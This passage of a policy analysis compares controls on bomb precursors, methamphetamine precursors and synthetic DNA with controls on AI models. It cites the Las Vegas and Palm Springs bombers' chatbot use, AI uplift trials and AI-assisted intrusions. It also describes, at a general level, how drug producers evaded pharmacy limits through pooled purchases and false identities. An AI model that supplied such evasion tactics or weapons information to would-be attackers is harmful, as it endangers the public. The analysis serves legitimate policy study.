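A register did no better than a licence on any benefit the committee considered, which fits the EU's decision to drop registration in 2019. A register's advantages were lower running costs and fewer lost sales. The choice between a ban and a licence was harder, because a ban would keep more of the chemicals from attackers but would give the authorities less information and might push more attackers towards other methods.

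No option ranked best overall, and the rankings don't measure how large the differences are. The committee lacked the data to estimate costs in dollars or the number of attacks each system would prevent. It asked DHS for a fuller analysis than a calculation of how many attacks a rule must stop to justify its cost. It recommended that governments and businesses focus on retail sales, especially online, but did not recommend any of the three controls.

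A fourth option was to add no new restrictions but do more training, reporting and inspection under existing law. The committee wanted more federal support for voluntary work of this kind, though its record was mixed. One trade body of explosives makers covered more than 90 per cent of its industry and required members to follow its safety guidelines. A newer scheme for fertiliser businesses had enrolled 2,282 facilities by the end of 2016, but only 452 had reached full compliance. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said it had to keep revisiting shops because staff changed so often.

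The committee left warning labels out of every option. Shop assistants could use a label to identify a product they should watch, but customers might also learn from it why the product is worth stealing.

The largest gap in the evidence was whether any existing US control had made an attack less likely. For some schemes, the committee could find out only how many businesses took part. Data on the chemicals used in bombs were also sparse. Most US explosives incidents involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material, so even a perfect precursor law would not affect them.

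### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded mostly with fireworks and fuel to the entrance of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the vehicle exploded, and seven people suffered minor injuries.

Las Vegas police said six days later that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. He had asked it about exploding targets and ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the chatbot had given him information already available online and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

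McMahill said Livelsberger had bought his two handguns legally. Licensed gun dealers must run a background check, but a buyer with no disqualifying record passes it. Federal law doesn't require a background check for consumer fireworks or fuel. The police account didn't mention any seller refusing him or reporting a purchase.

In the second attack, on 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. In June federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park, of Washington state, with supplying materials for the bomb. They alleged that Park had shipped Bartkus a large amount of ammonium nitrate and had paid for more in the days before the bombing. An FBI agent said in a sworn statement that Bartkus had also used an AI chat program, which the agent did not name, to look up information about explosives.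 Park died in federal custody later that month, so no court tested the allegations.

Congress had told DHS to register this chemical in 2007, but the rule was still unfinished, so no federal law required a seller to identify either man or check his name. Investigators worked out the supply route only after the bombing.

But a finished register might not have stopped the sales. The watchlist check would have blocked Park only if his name was already on the list, and officials did not say that it was. A registered buyer can also pass the goods to someone else. The register would have recorded repeated purchases by a private individual, but, as in Europe, that would have helped only if someone reviewed the entries in time.

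The chat records were also useful to investigators afterwards. In both cases, officials described the conversations only after the attack. The officials did not show that either man learned anything from a chatbot that he couldn't have found elsewhere, or that he would have given up without it.

### Whether to control the purchase or the model

People who would rather control the purchase can cite OpenAI's statement about Las Vegas. If the information was already public, a refusal from ChatGPT would have sent Livelsberger to a search engine. Instructions were already easy to find when the National Academies studied the problem, and the Oslo bomber of 2011 built his bomb without a chatbot. A check at the shop applies to every buyer, wherever they found instructions, and doesn't affect the many people who ask a model about chemistry for ordinary reasons.

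The two attacks also show how much this argument depends on the material used. Ammonium nitrate comes from a few factories, and most private individuals do not need large amounts of it. But no government could reasonably vet everyone who fills a can at a petrol station, and fireworks are on open sale in much of the country. Congress had already voted for a purchase control that was relevant to the Palm Springs attack, but it is hard to see which purchase a shop should have stopped before the Las Vegas attack.

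Screening of synthetic DNA is probably the best current example of a control on a physical input. Biologists order DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. A group of large suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. A DNA supplier has more information than a fertiliser dealer, because the order itself shows what the customer wants to make. But screening needs updating as AI improves. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software had missed many harmful proteins redesigned with AI, and that an update caught most but not all of them.

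The case for controlling the model starts from the difference between having instructions and being able to follow them. A capable model can answer questions and notice a user's mistakes as often as the user likes, which a published guide can't do. If lack of skill stops most would-be attackers, then the public availability of the information is weak evidence of how much a model adds.

Results from experiments on this question have changed as models have improved. In January 2024 researchers at RAND, a US research institute, reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did no measurably better with the language models then available than with the internet alone. In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those using only the internet.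 The groups were small, and someone who can write a good plan may still be far from able to build a weapon. But the best models are now well ahead of the one in that trial, so the 2024 result is a poor reason to assume that a chatbot adds nothing.

Better models could also make purchase controls less effective. In 2018, the National Academies listed as an open question how much expertise someone would need to get round a restriction on a particular chemical. A model that can supply some of that expertise reduces how much the person needs, so more people could substitute other chemicals. A government that relied only on controlling chemicals would have to restrict more of them, burdening ordinary buyers further, or accept that its controls stopped fewer people.

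Attacks on computer systems may not involve any purchase that could be controlled. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them, using the model for most of the work. The attackers needed computers, an internet connection and access to a capable model, and the company that provided the model was the only supplier with much chance of noticing what they were doing.

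## Cold medicine and methamphetamine: sales limits, logbooks and prescriptions

Bomb attacks are so rare that nobody can measure well how many a precursor law prevents. The effects of methamphetamine controls are much easier to measure because many people use the drug every day. Researchers can track its price, its purity and the number of users in hospital from month to month, and see how these change when a new control takes effect.

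American governments have also tried several kinds of control on the same two methamphetamine precursors, pseudoephedrine and ephedrine, which are closely related ingredients of cold and allergy medicines. They first regulated the companies that trade the chemicals in bulk, then the pharmacies that sell the tablets. Two states later required prescriptions. Cutting off bulk suppliers sometimes made methamphetamine scarce for months or a few years. Limits on pharmacy sales closed many small laboratories, but the drug stayed about as easy to get.

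### From bulk suppliers to the pharmacy counter

Illegal producers came to depend on these precursors partly because of earlier policing. According to *Methamphetamine*, a report for Congress (Franco 2007), motorcycle gangs dominated production until the 1980s, when police pressure led underground chemists to look for another method. They found a simpler one that used ephedrine and made a stronger drug.

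The first federal controls on the precursors took effect in 1989. They required importers, manufacturers and distributors to keep records, report suspicious deals and give the authorities 15 days' notice of a large import or export (Giommoni, 2024, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*). The authorities could suspend the shipment or disqualify the customer. Medicines were largely exempt at first. Rules that took effect in 1995 covered products containing only ephedrine, and further rules in 1996 and 1997 covered most other products, but not tablets in blister packs.

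By 2004 police were reporting more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents a year, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013). That year Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacies keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check photo identification and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed their own laws on retail sales by November 2005.

Congress followed with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006. It limits each customer to 3.6 grams of precursor a day and 9 grams a month. Sellers must keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check identification and record each buyer's name and address, the product, the quantity and the time. The act also limited imports and, as Franco notes, required the Departments of Justice and State to work with Mexico against smuggling.

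Pharmacists could not use paper logbooks to enforce the monthly limit across shops, because each saw only the sales at their own pharmacy. Many states therefore linked the records electronically. The clerk enters the customer's details, and the system adds up that person's purchases at every connected pharmacy and issues an alert to refuse any sale that would exceed the limit. By December 2012, 19 states had such a system, and 17 of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange, which medicine manufacturers pay for.

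In 2011 the exchange recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000 more, or 2.7 per cent of attempts. GAO does not estimate how many of the blocked customers were involved with methamphetamine. Some may have exceeded the limit by accident while buying for a family with colds.

Oregon began requiring a prescription for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. In Missouri, 63 cities and counties also required one. Neither Oregon nor Mississippi limited how much a doctor could prescribe, but both entered the prescriptions in a database that doctors and pharmacists could consult.

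### The supply shock of 1995

The best-documented disruption came in mid-1995, before any of these pharmacy rules, when the US authorities shut down a supplier that was diverting precursors to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent.

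Felony arrests for methamphetamine also halved. Arrests alone would be weak evidence, since they depend on what the police choose to do, but hospital records and drug tests showed a similar fall. In California, hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change. A general change in policing or hospital record-keeping would probably have affected those drugs too. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, so heavy users seem to have committed about as many other crimes when the drug was scarce.

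The market recovered quickly. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray report in their 2025 systematic review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, that the price increase lasted only four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were back near their old levels within 18 months.

The closure may not have been the only cause. The 1995 rules on ephedrine products, which took effect that August, may also have contributed. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by The Oregonian newspaper, gives a third possible cause: over the 18 months ending in 1995, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for drug cartels.

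The three events happened too close together for any study to cleanly separate their effects. But all three cut off bulk supply, so the evidence that supplier-level controls can work is stronger than the evidence for the effect of any one event. The shortage was so severe partly because few factories make these chemicals. A large methamphetamine producer who loses a bulk supplier cannot easily replace that supply from pharmacies.

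### Cunningham's time series and Mexico's import controls

James Cunningham and colleagues produced the largest body of work on precursor laws, twelve studies covering the United States, Canada and Mexico. They used a method called interrupted time-series analysis. The researcher takes a monthly series, such as hospital admissions, and models its usual trend, its seasons and the tendency of one month to resemble the last. The model then estimates whether the series moved to a new level when the law took effect. In its simplest form:

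Admissions in month t = usual pattern in month t + ω × S

S is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards, so ω is the estimated change. But ω also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. Most of the studies therefore include the same test on a series that the law should not have affected, usually admissions or arrests for another drug.

The table shows the estimated changes in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions after three sets of federal rules, from the summary in Giommoni.

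| Rules taking effect | California | Arizona | Nevada |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1995 | −48% | −71% | −52% |
| 1996 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 1997 | −53% | −25% | −77% |

The 1996 result gives some confidence in the method, because the model did not find an effect for every regulation the researchers tested. Large producers apparently made little use of the products covered in 1996. The 1995 row does not independently confirm Dobkin and Nicosia's finding, because the two teams were probably measuring much the same event. Cunningham's team attributes to the law a fall that Dobkin and Nicosia attribute to the closure. Admissions began to rise again six months after the 1995 rules and a year after the 1997 rules.

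Mexican officials noticed that the country was importing more pseudoephedrine than its legal medicine makers needed, and from November 2005 they cut imports to match legitimate demand. In the following months, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 12 per cent in Mexico and 11 per cent in Texas, and the more potent form of the drug made up a much smaller share of US police seizures. But the number of Americans using methamphetamine did not measurably change.

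In March 2007 the Mexican authorities moved against Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company they accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Methamphetamine treatment admissions then fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas, and the estimated number of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 35 per cent. Researchers found no effect in either country when Mexico began requiring prescriptions that September. After a near-total ban in 2008, treatment admissions fell by 15 per cent in Mexico, but researchers detected no change in the United States, perhaps because the producers who depended on Mexican imports had already lost them.

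Giommoni finds the work on the US laws of the 1990s convincing but has doubts about the rest. Two of the Mexican studies date the first intervention to November 2005, when imports fell, while a third also counts an intervention in January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten its controls. The earlier date coincides with a sharp change in the drug seizures that the third study examined. Giommoni sees no evidence of manipulation but thinks the researchers should explain the choice. A researcher who can choose between several plausible dates is more likely to find one that matches a change in the data, so Giommoni wants researchers to register their plans for future studies in advance.

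The Canadian results are harder still to explain. Canada introduced three sets of controls between January 2003 and January 2004. Methamphetamine in the United States became purer after the first two and less pure after the third, and Canadian hospital admissions rose by about 20 per cent after both the second and the third. Cunningham's team suggested that large, skilled organisations had replaced small producers. Giommoni cites research that found the number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada grew over those years, which would be unexpected if a few large groups had taken over.

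### Fewer laboratories after the retail limits

Before the 2005 act, Congress had tried a milder retail limit in an act of 2000, which lowered the maximum purchase from 24 grams to 9. California passed a stricter law of its own. Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011) examined both laws in *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?* They found some evidence that the laws had reduced domestic production, but also evidence that the drug had become cheaper and purer and that more people were entering treatment. The results varied with the law, the outcome and the states used for comparison. Since a purchase limit is unlikely to have made methamphetamine cheaper, it is more plausible that supply was growing for other reasons and the limit was too weak to stop it.

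The stricter rules of 2004 to 2006 had a clearer effect on meth labs. Laboratory incidents fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, and officials at every level of government told GAO that the sales restrictions were the main reason.

States passed their laws at different times, so researchers could compare a state that had acted with others that had not yet done so. Dobkin, Nicosia and a third economist, Weinberg, did this for 35 states in 2014 and estimated that the laws cut laboratory seizures by 36 per cent. Another team estimated that state laws reduced seizures of small laboratories by 48 per cent and the federal purchase limits by 33 per cent. Together that makes 65 per cent, because the second reduction applies only to the laboratories that were left:

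1 − (0.52 × 0.67) ≈ 0.65

Both studies support a real decline, though its size is uncertain. The 2014 study found no change in the drug's price, consumption or arrests.

All of these figures count laboratories that the police found and reported, and they depend heavily on what counts as a laboratory. *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends* (McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2008) gives about 10,000 seizures of small laboratories for 2004. GAO's figure for the same year, which includes dump sites and abandoned chemicals and glassware, is more than twice as high. Police had to report an incident only if the DEA paid for the clean-up, and the DEA's clean-up fund was empty from February to October 2011. Some of the fall in reported laboratories that year may therefore have come from less reporting.

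### How groups of buyers stayed under the limits

Laboratory incidents more than doubled between 2007 and 2010, to over 15,000. Officials told GAO this was mainly because producers had adopted a new small-scale method that needed less medicine and had learned to split their purchases.

A cap on each customer does little to limit the total if a producer can recruit more customers. In purchase splitting, which police call "smurfing", several people each buy the legal amount at multiple shops and pool the boxes. Some groups were drug users and their relatives. Others worked for brokers, who recruited students, homeless people and the elderly, and often sold the medicine to Mexican trafficking organisations with large laboratories in California. Each purchase was within the limit, so the tracking system would not block it.

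A box that cost $7 or less at a pharmacy could sell for $30 to $100. Producers who bought from brokers therefore paid at least four times the pharmacy price, which suggests that the limits made production more expensive. But the markup also gave people a financial incentive to take part in the scheme.

Some groups also used false identification. Police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. The tracking system stopped one purchase in that time. False names also made the records unreliable as evidence, so prosecutors increasingly wanted witnesses or surveillance before bringing charges, which took far more police time than looking up a log.

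Officers in Indiana and Tennessee also said that blocking sales made suspects harder to identify. Their older systems let people exceed the limit and then told the police, who could use the offence to get a search warrant. The newer system refused the sale, so no offence took place. A state therefore has to choose whether preventing excess purchases matters more to it than being able to investigate them. Tracking still helped in some cases. A Tennessee task force put an alert on a known suspect, received an email when the suspect made a purchase, and found that the suspect had sold the medicine to a producer in Mississippi.

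GAO reported laboratory incidents for the three states that had used electronic tracking longest:

| | Tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Tracking didn't solve the problem, but these figures don't show that it had no effect. Incidents might have risen even faster without it. Tracking may also have raised the count by helping police find laboratories they would otherwise have missed. This may have happened in Queensland, Australia, where pharmacies began sharing sales records in 2005. Laboratory detections declined gradually at first, then rose significantly once 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined. Researchers who studied the scheme also considered changes in production methods and police practice as explanations.

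### Prescription rules compared with tracking

A prescription requirement makes purchase splitting much harder, because each recruited buyer has to persuade a doctor to prescribe the medicine. Police in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO that they knew of no laboratory supplied through forged prescriptions or visits to several doctors.

It is hard to tell how much Oregon's prescription rule reduced laboratory incidents. They had already fallen by nearly 63 per cent between 2004 and 2005, before the rule existed. Between 2005 and 2011 they also fell in every neighbouring state, including by 76 per cent in California and 94 per cent in Washington, although none of these states required a prescription. GAO compared Oregon with other states, allowing for differences such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico, and found that the rule was associated with a fall of more than 90 per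 cent in the rate of incidents. Cunningham's team compared Oregon with its neighbours and found no effect. GAO attributed the disagreement to differences in the models and in the dates on which the teams obtained their data. An estimate this sensitive to such differences is a poor basis for policy.

The evidence from Mississippi is better, because the state still had many laboratories when its rule began in 2010. Cunningham's team estimated that laboratory seizures fell by 50 per cent, and a separate team estimated 77 per cent. A rough comparison with neighbouring states suggests that the rule cut incidents by only about a quarter. Reported incidents in Mississippi fell by 66 per cent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011, while in most neighbouring states they fell by around 55 per cent. A 55 per cent fall would have left Mississippi with about 425.

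Neighbouring states are an imperfect control group, however. Arkansas tightened its own law in 2011, and Walmart began asking for prescriptions there, so part of the decline in Arkansas may have come from a similar policy. The comparison would then understate the effect of Mississippi's rule. It would overstate the effect if some producers moved from Mississippi to neighbouring states.

Missouri is a useful check because only some of its towns and counties required prescriptions. Incidents fell by nearly half from 2010 to 2011 in the south-east of the state, where most communities had such a rule, but rose by nearly 7 per cent in Missouri as a whole. The state also ran its own clean-up programme, so the gap in DEA money probably distorted its figures less. But the communities chose to adopt the rule, and they may also have been taking other action against laboratories.

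Residents of both prescription states could still buy the medicine in other states. People with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states after those states began tracking sales, and people with Oregon identification made over 30,000 in less than a year. Many of these buyers probably just wanted to treat colds, but whenever Oregon police could trace the pseudoephedrine from a laboratory, it had come from another state. Alabama responded by requiring a prescription from customers whose home state required one, and Arkansas by requiring one from nearly anyone without Arkansas identification. Such rules are one answer to out-of-state buying, which also weakened state controls on ammonium nitrate, but they work only if neighbouring states agree to help.

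### Foreign supply and the price of methamphetamine

Small laboratories were dangerous, but they made only about 20 per cent of the country's methamphetamine in 2006, according to McBride and colleagues. Large laboratories in the United States, Mexico and South-East Asia made the rest, and did not depend on small pharmacy purchases. If closing 36 per cent of small laboratories cut their output by 36 per cent, total supply would have fallen by only about 7 per cent. The fall may have been somewhat larger, since many small laboratories had already closed by 2006.

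Importers then replaced much of the lost production. Freylejer and Orr estimated in 2023 that the US retail controls had raised the cost of making methamphetamine domestically by 114 to 190 per cent. Mexican producers didn't face that increase, and their share of the market rose from around 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent in the areas nearest the border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in those farthest away. Giommoni and colleagues report that this switch to imports cut the effect of the controls on price by 62 to 83 per cent. A price that would have doubled without the extra imports would therefore have risen by only 17 to 38 per cent.

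This substitution explains how the controls could close laboratories without reducing drug use. It also explains why Mexico's controls mattered so much to the United States, since by 2005 they affected the Mexican producers who were taking over the U.S. market. Those producers eventually adapted too, by switching to starting chemicals other than pseudoephedrine.

The Czech Republic had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It tightened its retail rules for cold medicine in 2009, but a later study found no reduction in arrests or in hospital admissions for methamphetamine poisoning. The researchers thought organised groups had begun to bring in medicine from neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

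### What the 26 studies support

In their 2025 review, Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies that met their standards, covering 37 interventions against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Half of the wholesale controls worked (5 of 10), compared with 28 per cent of the retail controls (7 of 25). The other two interventions closed companies that were diverting chemicals, and both worked.

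These proportions understate the difference between the two levels, because a retail law could count as effective just by reducing the number of laboratories, whereas the wholesale successes included large changes in price, purity and hospital admissions. The 14 successes aren't fully independent evidence, though, because Cunningham's team wrote 12 of the 26 studies and several interventions happened within months of each other. Giommoni and colleagues also judged seven studies to have a high risk that some other event had influenced the results.

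The evidence is clearer when each outcome is considered separately:

| Control | Fewer laboratories | Less drug use | Lasting scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bulk supply disrupted, 1995 | Not measured | Yes, for up to 18 months | No |
| Mexican importer closed, 2007 | Not measured | Yes, for several years in one study | No |
| State retail limits, 2004–2006 | Yes | No change found | No |
| Electronic tracking in US states | No fall found | Not measured | No |
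| Mississippi prescriptions, 2010 | Yes | Not measured | No, price unchanged |

Having fewer home laboratories is a benefit even if people use as much of the drug as before. These laboratories catch fire and explode, and they poison the children who live with them. Tennessee removed 1,625 children from such homes between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70 million on their foster care. Mississippi recorded 81 per cent fewer drug-endangered children in the first year of its prescription rule. Oregon's clean-up costs fell from almost $980,000 in 2002 to about $43,000 in 2011, although much of that decline came before its prescription rule.

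The claim that supplier controls reduced drug use is also fairly strong for the 1990s but less certain for Mexico's action in 2007. One study found fewer American users until its data ended in 2014, although Giommoni and colleagues conclude that disruptions to the methamphetamine market typically last from four months to two years. Such a long effect from closing one company would be exceptional and needs confirmation from other data.

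The claim that pharmacy limits caused a lasting shortage of methamphetamine has the least support. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, a medical review, reports that the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year rose by 195 per cent between 2010 and 2018. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*, a study of three eastern US cities up to 2023, describes lower prices and higher potency in a region where methamphetamine had once been scarce. The limits were in force throughout both periods.

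Controls on the chemicals used to make other drugs may have longer-lasting effects. After a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to process cocaine, the drug's price doubled and the number of users fell by about a third, with little recovery for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine producers find it harder than methamphetamine producers to move or to change chemicals. But Giommoni had earlier raised two objections to crediting the rule with these changes. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, so a rule that affects processing should not change street prices at once. Colombia had also appointed a new defence minister in July 2006, who turned the army and police towards seizing cocaine and destroying laboratories, and this shift fits the timing about as well as the US rule does.

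Even the better studies treat each law as a single package, so someone designing a new control cannot learn from them whether the records, the inspections or the power to stop a shipment produced the effect. None of the studies measures in any depth how strictly officials enforced the rules. The most recent intervention in the review dates from 2010.

### What patients and pharmacies paid

The retail limits take time from most customers and reduce their privacy. Customers have to ask at the counter, show identification and leave their name in a database that police can search. Assuming that this added two minutes to each of the 15.5 million purchases the exchange recorded in 2011, customers spent more than 500,000 hours on it, and pharmacy staff spent as many again. Even if the exact figure is different, a short delay for each person clearly adds up to a large total. Manufacturers pay to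 run the exchange, so states and pharmacies get the software free, although GAO warned that this funding might not last.

Requiring a prescription puts a greater burden on patients. Some can get one by telephone, but others need an appointment, and people without insurance may have to pay the full price of the visit. GAO could not estimate the total burden. Pharmacy boards and patient groups reported few complaints, and doctors in both states noticed little extra work. This is weak evidence that the burden is small, since people who go without the medicine seldom complain to a pharmacy board.

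Sales figures from Mississippi suggest how many people may have given up on pseudoephedrine. Pharmacies there sold or dispensed about 749,000 packs of it in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of about three-quarters, not counting over-the-counter sales at Walmart. Sales of phenylephrine, the main alternative on open shelves, also fell slightly, when they should have risen if most of the lost buyers had been patients who still wanted a decongestant. Some of the pseudoephedrine had probably been going to methamphetamine laboratories, but some patients may have gone without a decongestant or decided that phenylephrine did not work.

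Those patients would have had a point, although the Food and Drug Administration's advisers still considered phenylephrine effective when GAO reported. In 2023 a new panel concluded that it does not relieve congestion when swallowed at the usual dose, and in 2024 the agency proposed removing it from cold medicines. Patients in the prescription states had therefore lost easy access to a drug that worked, and the substitute they could buy without a prescription did little, if anything, for congestion. Manufacturers have also tried to make pseudoephedrine tablets harder to convert into methamphetamine, which would spare patients the choice between getting a prescription and taking the weaker drug.

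Both states dropped their prescription rules. Oregon's legislature voted for repeal in 2021, by 54 to 4 in the House and 27 to 2 in the Senate. The Portland Tribune reported that Oregon would be the last state to end the requirement. Since January 2022, adults in Oregon have been able to buy pseudoephedrine without a prescription, within the federal limits. Pharmacies check each sale electronically and, according to a summary by the Oregon Legislature, must keep the log for at least two years. Police need a subpoena to see it.

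CHPA (2021), the manufacturers' association that had long opposed the prescription rule, called the repeal a major victory for consumers and noted that 37 other states already used the same kind of tracking. Bill Post, the lawmaker who steered the bill through the House, said of the old rule in Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021) that "it worked" and that "meth labs went way down to almost nothing." By then most of Oregon's methamphetamine had been coming from outside the state for years, a supply that a prescription rule for Oregon's patients could not affect.

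## Fertiliser and cold tablets reformulated to resist misuse

If nobody could turn cold tablets into methamphetamine, groups of buyers would have no reason to pool them and pharmacists would not need to log sales. Governments and manufacturers have tried for more than fifty years to make products that resist misuse, first with ammonium nitrate fertiliser and later with pseudoephedrine tablets. They have made misuse slower and more laborious, but no published test shows a version of either product that works as well as the original and prevents all misuse.

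### Diluted fertiliser in Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA began making bombs from fertiliser and other farm and garden chemicals partly because Northern Ireland's tighter rules on gelignite, a commercial explosive, had worked. In June 1972 a minister told the House of Lords that ammonium nitrate and a common weedkiller made up more than two-thirds of the explosives terrorists had used there that year, according to Hansard (1972), the official record of Parliament.

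From that month, nobody in Northern Ireland could make, sell or buy either chemical without a licence. But the rule covered fertiliser only if ammonium nitrate exceeded a set share of the mixture. Farmers could still buy weaker mixtures without a licence, so the law in effect made diluted fertiliser the standard product.

In the Commons debate on the order (Hansard, 1972), MPs put the extra cost of the main substitute at about £2 a ton. The substitute was also bulkier, so farmers had more to handle. The government offered to buy their remaining stocks at a price linked to the cost of the alternative, and to license people who could not manage without the stronger product. The minister in charge, David Howell, expected inconvenience rather than hardship.

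Several MPs supported the order but doubted that it would stop anyone. John Maginnis, the member for Armagh, compared it to closing time in pubs, which does not stop a man who wants a drink. Others pointed out that bombers could bring in the stronger fertiliser from the Republic of Ireland or Britain. The Republic introduced matching rules the same year, according to the Irish parliament's record, Oireachtas (2004). Britain did not, and twenty years later a minister confirmed in Hansard (1992) that shops in England could still sell fertiliser that Northern Ireland had banned.

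The bombers also learned to use the diluted product. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), which Congress ordered after the Oklahoma City bombing, drew on discussions with British police. It concluded that people had so far defeated every attempt to make ammonium nitrate harmless, including the one in Northern Ireland. The authorities kept adjusting the rule. A government answer in Oireachtas (2004) explains that in 1996 they applied the limit to every particle in a blended fertiliser, so a blend could no longer pass on its average strength.

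Dilution was not enough to end the bombings, which went on for more than two decades after 1972, but nobody knows how many more there would have been without dilution.

Northern Ireland has kept the controls. Under *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*, government guidance that took effect in June 2026, even a farmer or a company needs a licence for the stronger fertiliser. Police check each applicant's background, and a new licence costs £100. Few farmers need one, since most fertilisers in Northern Ireland contain a diluted form called calcium ammonium nitrate, according to ProtectUK, a counter-terrorism police website.

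The farm trade seems to have got used to this. The Northern Ireland Office's *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025) reports no objections to a plan to add more chemicals to the rules, and two agricultural trade bodies were among those who replied. But the office received only nine replies after writing to more than 200 people and organisations, and the plan did not reopen the old fertiliser limits, so the consultation is poor evidence of the burden of those limits.

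### The search for an additive after Oklahoma City

Dilution uses a lot of inactive material. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, members of Congress hoped for an additive that would stop fertiliser from exploding at all. Samuel Porter had patented a candidate in 1968, and Congress discussed it at hearings.

Porter had tested only small charges. When others tried larger ones, the treated fertiliser exploded. Mother Jones reports that the manufacturer ICI Explosives ran its test only after the hearing, in response to a lawsuit. So the fertiliser industry had opposed a bill on the subject before it had good evidence that the additive failed.

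The National Research Council's committee found no practical way to neutralise ammonium nitrate fertiliser. No additive worked reliably in modest amounts, and larger amounts might cost too much and make the fertiliser worse for crops. The committee also found that laboratories had no agreed test for whether a truckload would explode, and that nobody had thoroughly studied how the proposed additives would affect harvests, factories or prices. It advised against any requirement for fertiliser sold in bulk and asked for more research.

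It was stricter about bags sold in shops, recommending that retailers sell only mixtures that had passed a standard test, or else ask for identification and keep a record. A gardener loses little by using a weaker fertiliser, whereas American farming depended on the bulk product.

The committee also considered additives that make an explosive easier to find or trace without weakening it. Since 1980 Swiss manufacturers have mixed coded particles into explosives. Investigators can recover the particles after a blast and use them to look for the seller. The American market was several hundred times larger and more varied, and the committee thought that copying the Swiss would cost too much for the likely benefit.

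Other additives, called markers, give off a vapour that detectors can pick up. By 1991, 39 countries had signed a convention that requires markers in plastic explosives. Adding them to all commercial explosives would have cost 2 to 20 cents a pound, when most of these products sold for 10 to 15 cents a pound. Bombers could still have used unmarked old stock or homemade explosives, so the National Research Council preferred to spend money on detectors that need no marker.

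### A weaker product for European gardeners

Similarly, the European Union's (EU) general chemicals law bars the public from buying ammonium nitrate above a set strength but lets farmers and other professionals buy it, according to the European Commission. Gardeners therefore get a weaker product than farmers, who can still buy the original. Northern Ireland applies this limit in addition to its own, so a private person there cannot even get a licence for fertiliser above the EU strength.

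A rule that exempts farmers gives an attacker a reason to pose as one, as the Oslo bomber did. Attackers can also use explosives that don't require fertiliser. The bombs in Paris, Brussels and Manchester between 2015 and 2017 contained one made from other household chemicals, so those attacks can't be used to judge how well the fertiliser limit worked.

### Pakistani fertiliser in Afghan bombs

Calcium ammonium nitrate, the diluted fertiliser that most Northern Irish farmers use, became the main ingredient of the Taliban's bombs. Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, who ran the Pentagon's organisation for countering homemade bombs, told a Senate committee that more than 85 per cent of the bombs used against coalition forces in Afghanistan contained homemade explosives, and that about 70 per cent of those came from this fertiliser (Barbero, 2012, *Statement By Lieutenant General Michael D.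 Barbero*). The fertiliser was therefore in roughly 60 per cent of all the bombs. The insurgents had to process it first, but they had the time and people to do so.

Two factories in Pakistan made the fertiliser, and smugglers took it over the border. Bomb makers used an estimated 200 tons in 2012, and over the previous year coalition forces had seized more than 341 tons of fertiliser based on ammonium nitrate. Together these amounts were less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Pakistan's annual production, which was about 600,000 tons according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*. Cutting production enough to leave the bomb makers short would have ruined farmers first, whereas a safer formula would have applied to every bag, wherever it ended up.

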